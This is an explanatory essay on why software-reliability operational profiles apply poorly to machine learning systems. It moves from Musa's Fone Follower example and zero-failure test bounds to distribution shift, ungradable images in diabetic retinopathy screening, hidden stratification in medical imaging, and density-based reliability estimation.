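# Why operational profiles are hard to apply to machine learning systems

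## How an operational profile works in conventional software

An operational profile is a list of everything a software system does for its users, with the probability that each item occurs in use. Testers choose tests in the same proportions. If they get the proportions right, the share of tests that fail also predicts how often the system will fail in service. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, a discipline that John D. Musa helped to create at Bell Labs. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the idea to a book he co-wrote in 1987 and explains that he originally wanted tests to be as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would apply to real use.

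Machine learning systems fit this scheme badly. They are built around a learned model, a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. A learned model may have only one operation, such as "classify this image", and a list with a single entry at 100 percent doesn't help testers decide what to test. Nearly all the risk lies in the situations that produce the images, such as a dim room, a wet road or a patient with two diseases. Understanding which parts of Musa's method fail for these systems requires knowing how they work on the software he designed them for.

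### Building the profile

In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa defines an operation as a major system task that returns control when complete. The operational profile is the complete set of operations with their probabilities of occurrence. Musa distinguishes a failure, which is any departure of the running system from what its users need, from a fault, which is the defect in the code that causes the failure.

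His running example is Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T project. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they want to receive calls at different times. Fone Follower then forwards incoming voice and fax calls. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014), Laurie Williams's tutorial on Musa's course material, explains how to turn such a description into a profile. The team first identifies the people and systems that can start an operation, which for Fone Follower are subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network and Fone Follower itself. For each, it lists the operations, using requirements, user manuals and earlier releases, and an expert reviews the list. The team then finds out how often each operation occurs and divides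 each rate by the total. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations and takes about half a staff hour per operation.

In Musa's experience, the rates are usually easy to obtain because somebody in the company already has the numbers. System logs record them for earlier releases, and the business case for a new product usually estimates how much customers will use each function. If neither source is available, the team guesses. For large products, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a longer procedure, which Heiko Koziolek summarises in his chapter of *Dependability Engineering* (Hasselbring and Giesecke, 2005). It starts with types of customer and works down through types of user, system modes and functions to operations, multiplying the probabilities at each step. If small companies make up 70 percent of customers and 90 percent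 of their users are regular users, then regular users at small companies account for 63 percent of the total.

Williams prints the finished profile for Fone Follower, with 500 test cases shared out in proportion:

| Operation | Share of use | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process voice call, no pager, answered | 0.21 | 105 |
| Process voice call, pager, answered | 0.19 | 95 |
| Process fax call | 0.17 | 85 |
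| Process voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.13 | 65 |
| Process voice call, no pager, no answer | 0.10 | 50 |
| Process voice call, pager, no answer on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit a section of the phone number database | 0.009 | 5 |
| Sign up a new subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Remove a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover after the hardware fails | 0.000001 | 0 |

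Fax calls are 17 percent of use, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases. (These numbers are illustrative. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) puts fax calls at 15 percent.) Three operations round down to zero, so the method departs from strict proportion. Every operation gets at least one test case, and a rare operation gets more if its failure would be very serious. For example, the target for Fone Follower as a whole is 100 failures per million calls, but the target for recovery from a hardware failure is 0.025 per million, which is 4,000 times stricter. Recovery's share of use is 0.000001, so it gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases. A tester who adds cases this way has to reweight the results by each operation's true share of use before using them to forecast reliability.

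Besides forecasting, the profile helps a team decide where to put its effort. In a toy example from the tutorial, operation A makes up 90 percent of a system's use and operation B 10 percent. Each contains ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

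Musa's evidence from industry supports the same conclusion, though he was also promoting the method. He reports that for one AT&T switching system, customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten, system test time by half and development time by 30 percent. But AT&T had adopted all of software reliability engineering between the two releases he compares, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the operational profile.

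### What happens inside an operation

The tester then has to choose specific input values for each of the 85 fax-call test cases. Musa's rule in the StickyMinds article is to choose among the possibilities with equal probability. The possibilities are usually equivalence classes, which are sets of input values, and the program processes each set differently. For example, one input variable of "process fax call" is the forwardee, the number that receives the forwarded call, and one of its equivalence classes is "Local calling area". After picking a class, the tester picks a specific phone number within it.

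So the profile has measured frequencies only down to the level of the operation. It includes the 17 percent figure for fax calls but not the share of those calls that go to a local number, which the equal-probability rule sets by convention.

Suppose an operation has m equivalence classes, and class j makes up a share qⱼ of real use and fails with probability fⱼ. In the field the operation fails with probability Σ qⱼ fⱼ, while the tests estimate the plain average, (1/m) Σ fⱼ. The two are equal, and the convention is harmless, if a class's share of use is uncorrelated with its failure probability. This is true, for example, if all classes are equally common or all fail equally often.

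When that does not hold, the estimate can be far off. Suppose four of five classes of fax call fail once in 1,000 times and the fifth fails once in 20. Equal-probability tests will put the operation's failure probability near 0.011. If the fifth class makes up 1 percent of fax calls, the true figure is about 0.0015, so the estimate is about seven times too high. If it makes up 60 percent, the true figure is about 0.030, and the estimate is too low by a factor of almost three. Measuring the 17 percent more accurately would not correct either error.

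Musa's classes follow the code. The same lines handle every local number, so one local number can fairly represent the rest. If a class turns out to matter, the tester can make it a separate operation with its own frequency. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that two operations should differ by more than 100 lines of source code. The 1993 procedure also lets designers split a command into two functions when use differs strongly between ranges of its parameters. Musa considered assigning a probability to every input state the program can meet, but Koziolek notes in a chapter of Hasselbring and Giesecke that in practice nobody can normally write out a complete profile of that kind.

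### From test results to a reliability claim

Let pᵢ be the share of operation i in use and fᵢ the probability that the operation fails when it runs. The probability that the system fails on the next request is then

λ = Σ pᵢ fᵢ

with the sum over all operations. A system with a dreadful but very rare operation can have a small λ, and so can a system whose common operations are nearly perfect.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines the operational profile more finely, as the set of probabilities of all input cases. An input case fixes every variable that affects the program's behaviour. Under this definition, λ is the total probability of the input cases on which the program fails. Later work on learned models starts from this version, with a probability density over inputs.

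Their definition also explains why drawing tests from the profile helps even a tester who only wants to find bugs. They call the probability that a fault causes a failure on a randomly chosen case the "size" of the fault, and sizes vary enormously. They cite Adams's study of systems in the field, where about 30 percent of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever tester can find many such faults without making the system much more reliable, whereas random tests from the profile tend to find the large faults first.

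The best-known claim from such testing concerns a run with no failures at all. Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the profile and the system handles every one correctly. If the true failure probability is λ, a clean run of that length has probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. Large values of λ make a clean run very unlikely, so the tester can rule out every λ for which the probability falls below 5 percent. The largest value that survives solves (1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, and so with 95 percent confidence

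λ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Running 3,000 tests without a failure therefore supports a bound of about one failure per thousand requests.

In the Fone Follower example, the tutorial allows the whole telephone service 200 failures per million calls. It subtracts 95 for the telephone network, 1 for the hardware and 4 for the operating system, which leaves 100 for the product, a failure probability of 0.0001. If each of the 500 test cases ran once without a failure, the formula would give a bound of 0.006, which is 60 times the objective. Meeting the objective would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

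Musa mostly used a reliability-growth model instead, a statistical curve that estimates the current failure rate as debugging goes on. His testers found failures, fixed the faults and fitted the model to the record of failures. They considered release when the estimated rate fell to half the objective, which left room for error in the estimate. For bought-in components, he used a chart that shows after each failure whether to accept the component, reject it or keep testing. In the example in Musa's 1999 paper, the objective is 4 failures per million calls. The first two failures come after 187,500 and 312,500 calls, which is too early to decide. The third comes after 1.25 million calls, which is late enough to accept the component. All of these methods, including the clean run, need tests that resemble actual use.

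### Five assumptions

The step from "the tests went well" to "the system will rarely fail in service" rests on five things.

1. The list of operations is complete. An operation that nobody listed gets no tests, and its term is missing from the sum for λ. Conventional software helps here, because somebody had to write code for every operation it can perform.

2. The team knows how often each operation occurs. These are the pᵢ, and they come from logs, business cases or guesses.

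3. Failure varies little within an operation. Otherwise the equal-probability choice among equivalence classes can give the wrong fᵢ, as in the fax example above.

4. Each test has a clear pass or fail. Littlewood and Strigini use the usual term, oracle, for whatever decides whether a test run succeeded. For conventional software an oracle can be quite cheap. Course slides from RIT describe a verifier, a second and simpler program that computes the expected result from a model of what the software ought to do, which lets testers run millions of tests instead of hundreds. An oracle that misses failures weakens the bound directly. If it catches a fraction c of them, a clean run only limits c × λ, and the bound on λ grows from 3/n to 3/(cn).

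5. The tests are independent draws from a profile that holds still. The formula (1 − λ)ⁿ multiplies the same probability n times over, so each test has to be a fresh draw, and the profile behind the draws has to be the one that users will generate next month. Control software strains the first half of this, because one sensor reading resembles the last. Littlewood and Strigini's answer is to let a whole sequence of readings count as a single input case.

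A test run without failures is not evidence for any of the five. The bound of 3/n has no term for a wrong profile, and it shrinks as n grows whether or not the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini write that the accuracy of the result depends crucially on how well the tests reproduce the statistics of real operation.

### How far ordinary software strained them

Studies disagree on how much errors in an operational profile affect reliability estimates. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random flow graphs to stand in for programs, put errors into the profile and computed reliability estimates from four growth models. They found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, and called for more robust models. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational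 profile errors vs testing accuracy* (1996), Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella used a software system with known faults, so they could compare the models' estimates with its true reliability. The models' accuracy did not suffer much under various profiles, though the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested. Musa reported in 1994 that the error in the failure rate is less than a fifth of the error in the profile's frequencies.

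The formula for λ partly reconciles them. If the team gets each pᵢ wrong by an amount δᵢ, the error in λ is Σ δᵢ fᵢ, and the δᵢ must add up to zero because the shares still add up to one. When all operations have the same failure probability, the errors therefore cancel, however bad the profile is. They matter when some operations fail much more often than others. With failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02, a shift in use from 90:10 to 80:20 raises λ by about two thirds, from 0.0029 to 0.0048. So the comforting results probably reflect how even the reliability of the tested systems was as much as they reflect profiles in general.

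Testing in proportion to use creates unevenness because it removes faults from common operations but leaves them in rare ones, as the tutorial's two-operation example shows. Koziolek recounts that James Whittaker and Jeffrey Voas based one of their two objections in 2000 on this problem. Users do things developers did not plan for, and they then reach the parts of the software that were tested least.

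Their other objection is that the profile leaves out many of a program's inputs. Most inputs come from the operating system, device drivers and other programs competing for memory rather than from a person, and Musa's profile had room for only a few environmental variables. Voas proposed to record these inputs on volunteers' machines and send them to an independent laboratory, which would anonymise them before developers saw them. AT&T had met a milder form of the problem years earlier, when its customers' use varied widely. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) therefore split the profile into one part for how a customer had configured the system and another for how the customer used it. In 2004 researchers proposed extending the definition of a profile, arguing that a list of operations does not adequately represent use for most industrial applications.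 A 2014 survey, *Software testing with an operational profile*, used a taxonomy to classify the varieties of profile in the literature and still found many open questions about how to define one.

The largest test of whether pre-release use resembles real use comes from Microsoft. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) compared 1.4 million machines running the released Windows 7 with 24,000 machines on one pre-release version and 34,000 on a later one. The comparison covered application crashes, application hangs and system crashes in the first seven hours of active use. The usual practice was to forecast the failure rate after release by taking the pre-release rate and correcting it for the bugs fixed since. That forecast was off by about 36 percent for the first version and by about 89 percent for the later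 one, even though the later one was closer to release.

The team thought the likely cause was who used the machines and how. Five characteristics stood out, all of which differed between the pre-release and post-release machines: the number of applications a machine ran, whether the manufacturer had pre-installed Windows, whether Windows was the 64-bit version, and whether the machine belonged to either of two language regions. The number of applications mattered most. Machines near the top of the range had about three times as many application crashes as machines near the bottom, and volunteers who test pre-release operating systems run a lot of applications.

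To correct for the differences, Li and colleagues sorted machines into ten clusters by usage and resampled the pre-release machines until each cluster had the share it would have after release. This improved the accuracy of the forecasts by about 59 percent overall. Reweighting can therefore help when a profile is poor, but the data limited it in two ways. Microsoft's experts had named 27 characteristics that might matter, and the data covered only 18 of them. The data also lacked properly pre-installed machines from before release, because manufacturers do not ship machines with an unfinished operating system. Reweighting cannot produce a group that is absent from the sample, so the team had to drop pre-installed machines from both sides of the comparison.

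Musa knew that profiles were imperfect, but he argued in the StickyMinds article that a profile with some wrong frequencies is still far better than none. He was mostly right about allocating effort, as the two-operation example shows. The team that spends nine hours on A and one on B ends with 1.8 weighted faults if A is 90 percent of use. If A is only half of use, it ends with 5, the same as if it had split its time evenly. The profile leads to a worse result than an even split only if it is wrong about which operation is more common. The forecast has no such margin for error, because in the second case the team has told its customers to expect 1.8 weighted faults and delivered 5.

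## The real-world situations behind one call to a model

A team can get every frequency in an operational profile right and still forecast a learned model's reliability badly. The profile gives how often each kind of request reaches the software, but the model's errors depend mostly on what happened before each request.

Eye screening for people with diabetes is a well-studied example. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In a screening programme, a nurse photographs the back of each eye and a learned model judges whether the patient should see a specialist. The software has one operation, "grade this photograph", which makes up 100 percent of its use.

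### From a patient to a function call

Every photograph starts with a situation, such as a 64-year-old man with small pupils and an early cataract sitting in a bright room. Capture turns this situation into an input through selection, sensing, recording and preprocessing.

Patient selection determines which images a screening model receives, much as a taxi company's choice of routes determines which roads a driverless car uses. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) analysed handheld-camera images from 5,752 patients and found less retinopathy than expected, possibly because people who already knew they had the disease saw no need to take part. If so, the model was tested on a healthier group than the local population.

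Researchers can also exclude images after they are taken. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) describes its setting as real clinical practice, but the researchers kept only the 7,195 of 7,454 images that staff had scored as clear enough to grade. This reduced the number of patients from 3,270 to 3,189. A working programme would still need to give the other 81 patients an answer.

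Sensing depends on the camera, the room, the nurse and the eye. One study of Thailand's national screening programme, *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022), lists seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Comparisons between clinics can't easily separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the patients, but *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019) photographed the same 700 patients before and after drops widened their pupils. The share of patients with an ungradable image of at least one eye fell from 31.0 percent without the drops to 11.4 percent with them. The graders were physicians, so the study doesn't directly measure a model's errors, but it shows how much one change in the way images are taken can alter the inputs, even with the same patients.

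Software then stores the photograph, perhaps compresses or crops it, and checks that it meets the model's requirements. These requirements also exclude some patients. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) ran two commercial systems on the same group of patients. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for a patient with only one eye. RetCAD accepts one to eight images. Missing images prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8 percent of the patients and RetCAD from analysing 5.7 percent.

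Only then does the program call the model. A usage log in Musa's sense records the call and nothing earlier. If the clinic also stores the image, an engineer can recover some of the history from it, such as the brightness. But no image file records that a patient with known disease stayed at home. (Companies that run language models can log the whole prompt, which gives them more to work with.)

### How risk changes while the profile stays fixed

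The earlier formula for λ multiplied each operation's share of use, pᵢ, by a single failure probability, fᵢ. Writing out what fᵢ consists of gives

λ = Σ pᵢ ∫ f(x) qᵢ(x) dx

Here x is one input, such as a photograph, and f(x) is the probability that the model gets it wrong. The input distribution qᵢ(x) describes how probable each input is, given that somebody has requested operation i. The integral averages f over this distribution.

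The screening software has one operation, so p₁ = 1 and the formula shrinks to λ = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx. The operational profile has dropped out entirely. If use moves from q to a new distribution q′, then λ changes by

∫ f(x) [q′(x) − q(x)] dx

which has no p in it. The change is zero only if the inputs that become more common are, on average, exactly as hard for the model as the ones they replace.

The same formula holds for conventional software, but there Musa's input classes followed the code, so a tester could find their boundaries by reading the program. A typical image classifier runs the same arithmetic on every photograph, with no separate branch for dim rooms or cataracts, so a tester can't find the classes that way.

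It also helps to write the chain of capture into q. Let π(s) be how common situation s is in the world, a(s) the chance that selection lets it through, and k(x | s) the probability that the remaining steps turn it into input x. Then, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

q(x) ∝ Σ π(s) a(s) k(x | s)

with the sum over all situations. An ageing population changes π. A new rule about whom to invite changes a, and a new camera or a broken blind changes k. Each can raise or lower λ without altering the number of calls or what they ask for. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend causal reasoning of this general kind because it opens decisions about data collection and preprocessing to scrutiny.

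An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two clinics use the same model, and each makes 1,000 identical calls a day. The model errs on 2 percent of clear images and 20 percent of dim ones. Dim images are 5 percent of the total at clinic A and 40 percent at clinic B, which has no room it can darken. The error rates are then

- clinic A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%
- clinic B: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%

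The two clinics have identical usage logs, but clinic B gets more than three times as many wrong answers. The whole difference comes from the 35 percent of images that are dim at B but would have been clear at A. The chance of a wrong answer is 18 percentage points higher for each of these images, which raises B's overall error rate by 0.35 × 18 = 6.3 points.

Suppose the developer now makes the software reject every dim image.

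| Per day (invented figures) | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model grades everything | 29 | 92 |
| Dim images rejected under the new rule | 50 | 400 |
| Errors among the images it still grades | 19 | 12 |

Among graded images, the error rate is now 2 percent at both clinics. If an evaluation leaves out rejected images, the clinics look equally good, even though clinic B sends 400 people a day away without a result. The developer has turned wrong answers into missing ones, which may well be safer, but a reliability figure has to include both.

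### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read an eye photograph. Google Health's model identified retinopathy with more than 90 percent accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

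*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. Emma Beede, who led the work, describes the method in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, her team regularly visited the clinics, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study measured the model's accuracy at the same time. Beede's team documented the conditions in which nurses took the photographs, which an accuracy study usually leaves out. The team did not set out to measure how much each feature of a clinic changed the error rate.

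Developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and built it to reject images below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020), a case study of the deployment, adds that clinics lacked screening rooms suited to high-quality photographs.

When the system rejected an image, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean time off work and a long trip. Nurses retook photographs or tried to edit them, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and one nurse reported that on a slow connection the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

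Beede's team responded by changing the protocol. An ungradable image had automatically led to a referral, but now eye specialists first reviewed it alongside the patient's medical records to check that a referral was needed. This made the consequences of a rejection less serious, even though the model and the photographs stayed the same.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and found 94.7 percent accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. This high accuracy is consistent with Beede and colleagues' account, because a model can be accurate on average while some clinics struggle to take usable photographs. The study also reports that 31.5 percent of patients received a referral, a total that combines people who had retinopathy, a swollen central retina or poor eyesight with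 people whose images the system could not grade. A log that recorded only referrals would therefore not show how many came from disease and how many from unusable images.

Okolo argues that the developers would have found the clinics' problems sooner if they had understood the existing workflow before deploying the system. That seems right about the lighting, which anyone visiting a clinic could have noticed. But to learn what share of photographs would be too poor, someone would have had to take photographs there, not just visit.

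### Capture in more recent deployments

Ungradable images are still a problem, though how common they are varies a lot. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of deployed systems, found that between 3 and 24 percent of images were ungradable. Reported causes included cataracts or other clouding of the eye in six studies and small pupils in two. In one study, the AI system rated 36 percent of images ungradable, compared with 16 percent for an ophthalmologist.

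A model can also accept too many poor photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared a model with human graders on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. The humans judged 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The model rejected only 4 of those 50 and graded the other 46. A patient with a clouded eye would have received an answer based on a photograph that an expert considered unreadable, and staff would not have seen the frequent refusals that annoyed the Thai nurses.

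Clinics can reduce the number of ungradable images they capture. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025) lists two deployments that did so, one by giving the photographer real-time feedback and the other by widening patients' pupils when needed. Reporting of ungradable images is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had left these images out of their results. In the two-clinic example, this would mean estimating the 2 percent but omitting the 50 or the 400.

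### Variation inside a single label

Even perfect photographs would differ in what they show. A label such as "lung cancer" or "fracture" covers several conditions that look different, and some are harder to recognise than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for such unrecognised subsets and measures how much performance differs between them.

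In two of the three tasks, a radiologist gave the cases finer labels. One was finding hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, with a model that had already achieved near-perfect results. The other was telling normal from abnormal X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand. The third task was finding a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist first looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

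For hip fractures, the table gives sensitivity, the share of fractures the model detected. For the other tasks, it gives the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task and subset | Subset's share of the class | Whole task | Subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fracture: subtle fractures | 6% | 0.981 | 0.900 |
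| Hip fracture: cervical fractures | 13% | 0.981 | 0.911 |
| Pneumothorax: with a chest drain | 80% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pneumothorax: without a chest drain | 20% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Abnormal limb: metal hardware | 11% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal limb: worn joints | 43% | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The chest drain result is the most worrying. A drain means that doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the model does best on the patients who need it least. Its AUC falls to 0.77 on untreated cases, which can be fatal. The developers' overall figure was accurate for their test set, in which four out of five cases had drains. Far fewer new arrivals in an emergency department would have drains, so the overall figure would probably be much too optimistic there, even though the operation would still be called "look for a pneumothorax".

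Rarity explains only part of the pattern. Metal hardware is rare but obvious, and the model handled it well. Worn joints are common, but 40 percent of them were originally labeled normal, so the model learned from wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't think the worn joints matter much clinically. The hip-fracture gap was measured on only 38 subtle fractures, so a sensitivity of 0.900 means about four misses, although the difference from performance on the whole task was statistically significant.

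We can apply the within-operation formula to these figures. At the first hospital, where 6 percent of fractures were subtle, an overall sensitivity of 0.981 implies a sensitivity of about 0.986 on all other fractures. If both sensitivities stayed the same at a second hospital where 30 percent of fractures were subtle, overall sensitivity there would be 0.7 × 0.986 + 0.3 × 0.900 = 0.960. The share of fractures that the model misses would rise from 1.9 to 4.0 percent.

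*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined models that classify regions of a mammogram. Many subgroup studies look at race, age and imaging features one at a time, but these are related, so this study adjusted for the overlap. After that adjustment, architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality. Race and breast density were not significantly linked to missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms. A team that split its test set only by race and density would not have found the weakness on architectural distortion.

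In pathology, where models analyse images of tissue, the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) lists hidden stratification among the main reasons systems with excellent overall scores fail. It adds no measurements of its own, but recommends that developers report results separately by tumour grade, stage, tissue type, treatment and scanner, among other things.

### Whether finer categories solve the problem

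This recommendation is also the natural defence of the operational profile. If "grade this photograph" is too coarse, a team can split it into "grade a clear photograph" and "grade a dim photograph" and measure how often each occurs. Musa advised testers to make an important input class its own operation.

In the two-clinic example, the team knows that the model errs on 2 percent of clear images and 20 percent of dim ones, so it needs only the share of dim images at a new clinic to forecast the error rate there. This assumes that dim images are equally hard at every clinic. If those at clinic B are darker than those at clinic A, the 20 percent measured at A will be too low for B. In general, a category gives a sound forecast if the model's failure probability is roughly the same for every input in it, or if the mix of inputs within it is the same in testing as in use. Splitting a category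 is an attempt to meet the first condition.

Splitting the inputs by more conditions quickly produces too many categories to test. If ten conditions might affect an eye photograph, such as brightness, blur, pupil size, cataract, camera model and age, and each has five levels, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Even if each of the 7,651 patients in the Thai accuracy study had fallen into a different combination, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, showing that the model fails on no more than 1 percent of a category takes about 300 tests without an error, so covering every combination would take almost three billion tests.

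Testing every combination would be unnecessary if the conditions mattered only singly or in pairs. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Every photograph belongs to 45 of these at once, so 7,500 well-balanced photographs would supply 300 examples of each, which a serious medical project could manage. This assumes that no three conditions together cause the model trouble that none of their pairs would reveal. A small pupil, a cataract and a weak flash might cause such trouble, since each reduces the light that reaches the sensor.

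In open settings, developers can't even finish listing the conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that they can't collect data for every combination of inputs, such as every camera image paired with every laser scanner reading. They have to assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples they collected.

A harder problem is that somebody has to think of the condition first. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat background snow as evidence of a bear. People listing categories for such a system would probably think of breed, distance, pose and lighting. They would have little reason to list the ground under the animal, because it wouldn't make a person mistake a dog for a bear. But a model learns whatever separated the classes in its training images. The chest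 drain is a measured example of this problem. It is a sign of treatment, not disease, and radiologists only found out that it mattered by looking at the model's mistakes.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subsets, each with a different weakness.

- In schema completion, experts write down the subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly. This lets a profession agree on standards, but it can't reveal a subclass that the experts leave out, and a new treatment or an unfamiliar disease can make the list obsolete.

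- In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. This is how the chest drains came to light. It can turn up features that nobody expected, but it depends on the auditor's eye and is likely to miss rare subsets.

- In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the test cases into clusters according to the model's internal representation of them, and a person then examines the clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, this worked well: 17 percent of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. For the limb X-rays it hardly worked at all. Hardware appeared in 29 percent of one cluster and 26 percent of the other.

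Auditing and clustering both start from existing test images. If all the bears in the test set stand in snow and none of the dogs do, a model that tells them apart by the snow makes no mistakes, so there are no errors to audit. Its reliance on snow becomes visible only when an image breaks the pattern, such as one of a dog in snow.

Finally, someone has to assign each input to a category, both in testing and in use. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) notes that a developer can test subsets separately only if the data came with the information that identifies them, such as the scanner model or the patient's age. Other categories depend on judgement. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), readers in one screening programme called from 3 to 27 percent of images ungradable.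 A profile that lists 10 percent of images as ungradable means little unless it also specifies who judged them. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) used two experienced quality controllers, a three-point scale and a rule that counted an image as ungradable whenever the two disagreed. This procedure is sound for a study, but applying it to every photograph in a national programme would be expensive.

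Finer categories do work when engineers control how inputs are captured. For example, a factory might bolt a camera above a conveyor belt, inside a hood with its own lamp. Every part arrives at the same distance and in the same light, and the factory's order system already records which of, say, twelve part types is passing. Here "inspect part type 7" is a good operation. Its frequency comes from the production schedule. Its inputs barely vary, so the mix in testing matches the mix in use, and a test result for type 7 also applies to next week's parts. By building the hood, the team met the second of the two conditions without having to list how light, distance or background might affect the model.

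Medicine can control some of the conditions under which images are taken. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), staff took 1,996 eye photographs with a single device under identical lighting, and 1,992 were gradable. The comparison with Thailand is loose, because the patients and the software were different too. But all four failures came from cataracts, which a standard camera setup can't remove. Similarly, the hood in a factory fixes the light, but it can't prevent a supplier from delivering a part with a kind of crack that nobody has photographed before.

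## Estimating how often each kind of input occurs

If "grade this photograph" is too coarse and finer categories multiply out of control, the most direct repair is to drop categories and give every possible input its own probability. The operational profile then becomes a probability density, Op(x), over all inputs x. The failure probability per input is

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. This is the eye-screening formula for a system with one operation, with Op as the new name for the input distribution q.

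Evaluating the integral requires knowing how probable each photograph is and which ones the model would get wrong, including photographs nobody has taken yet. A group based at the University of Liverpool has proposed a way to estimate both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) presented a first version in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed it further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and applied it to a simulated underwater robot.

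### Dividing the input space into cells

The group explains its method with a challenge from Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. A learned model must tell the classes apart, and an assessor who has seen only a sample of points must state an upper bound on λ.

Dong and colleagues first divided the square into cells. Each cell should be small enough that all points in it have the same correct label, because the later steps count any other label as an error. They estimated a separation of 0.004013 between classes from the smallest distances between known points of different classes. They then made each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

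The next step is to estimate how often an input lands in each cell. Most cells contain too few points to count, so the team used kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps:

Ôp(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

X₁ to Xₙ are the data points, d is the number of dimensions (two here) and K is the shape of the bump, a bell curve. The bandwidth h sets the bump's width. A small h gives a spiky density that mostly repeats the sample, and a large h smooths out real differences. The team chose h = 0.2 by cross-validation, checking how well each value predicted data held back from the fit. The probability of cell i, written Opᵢ, is the density at its centre times its area of 0.000016, and estimating it requires no labels.

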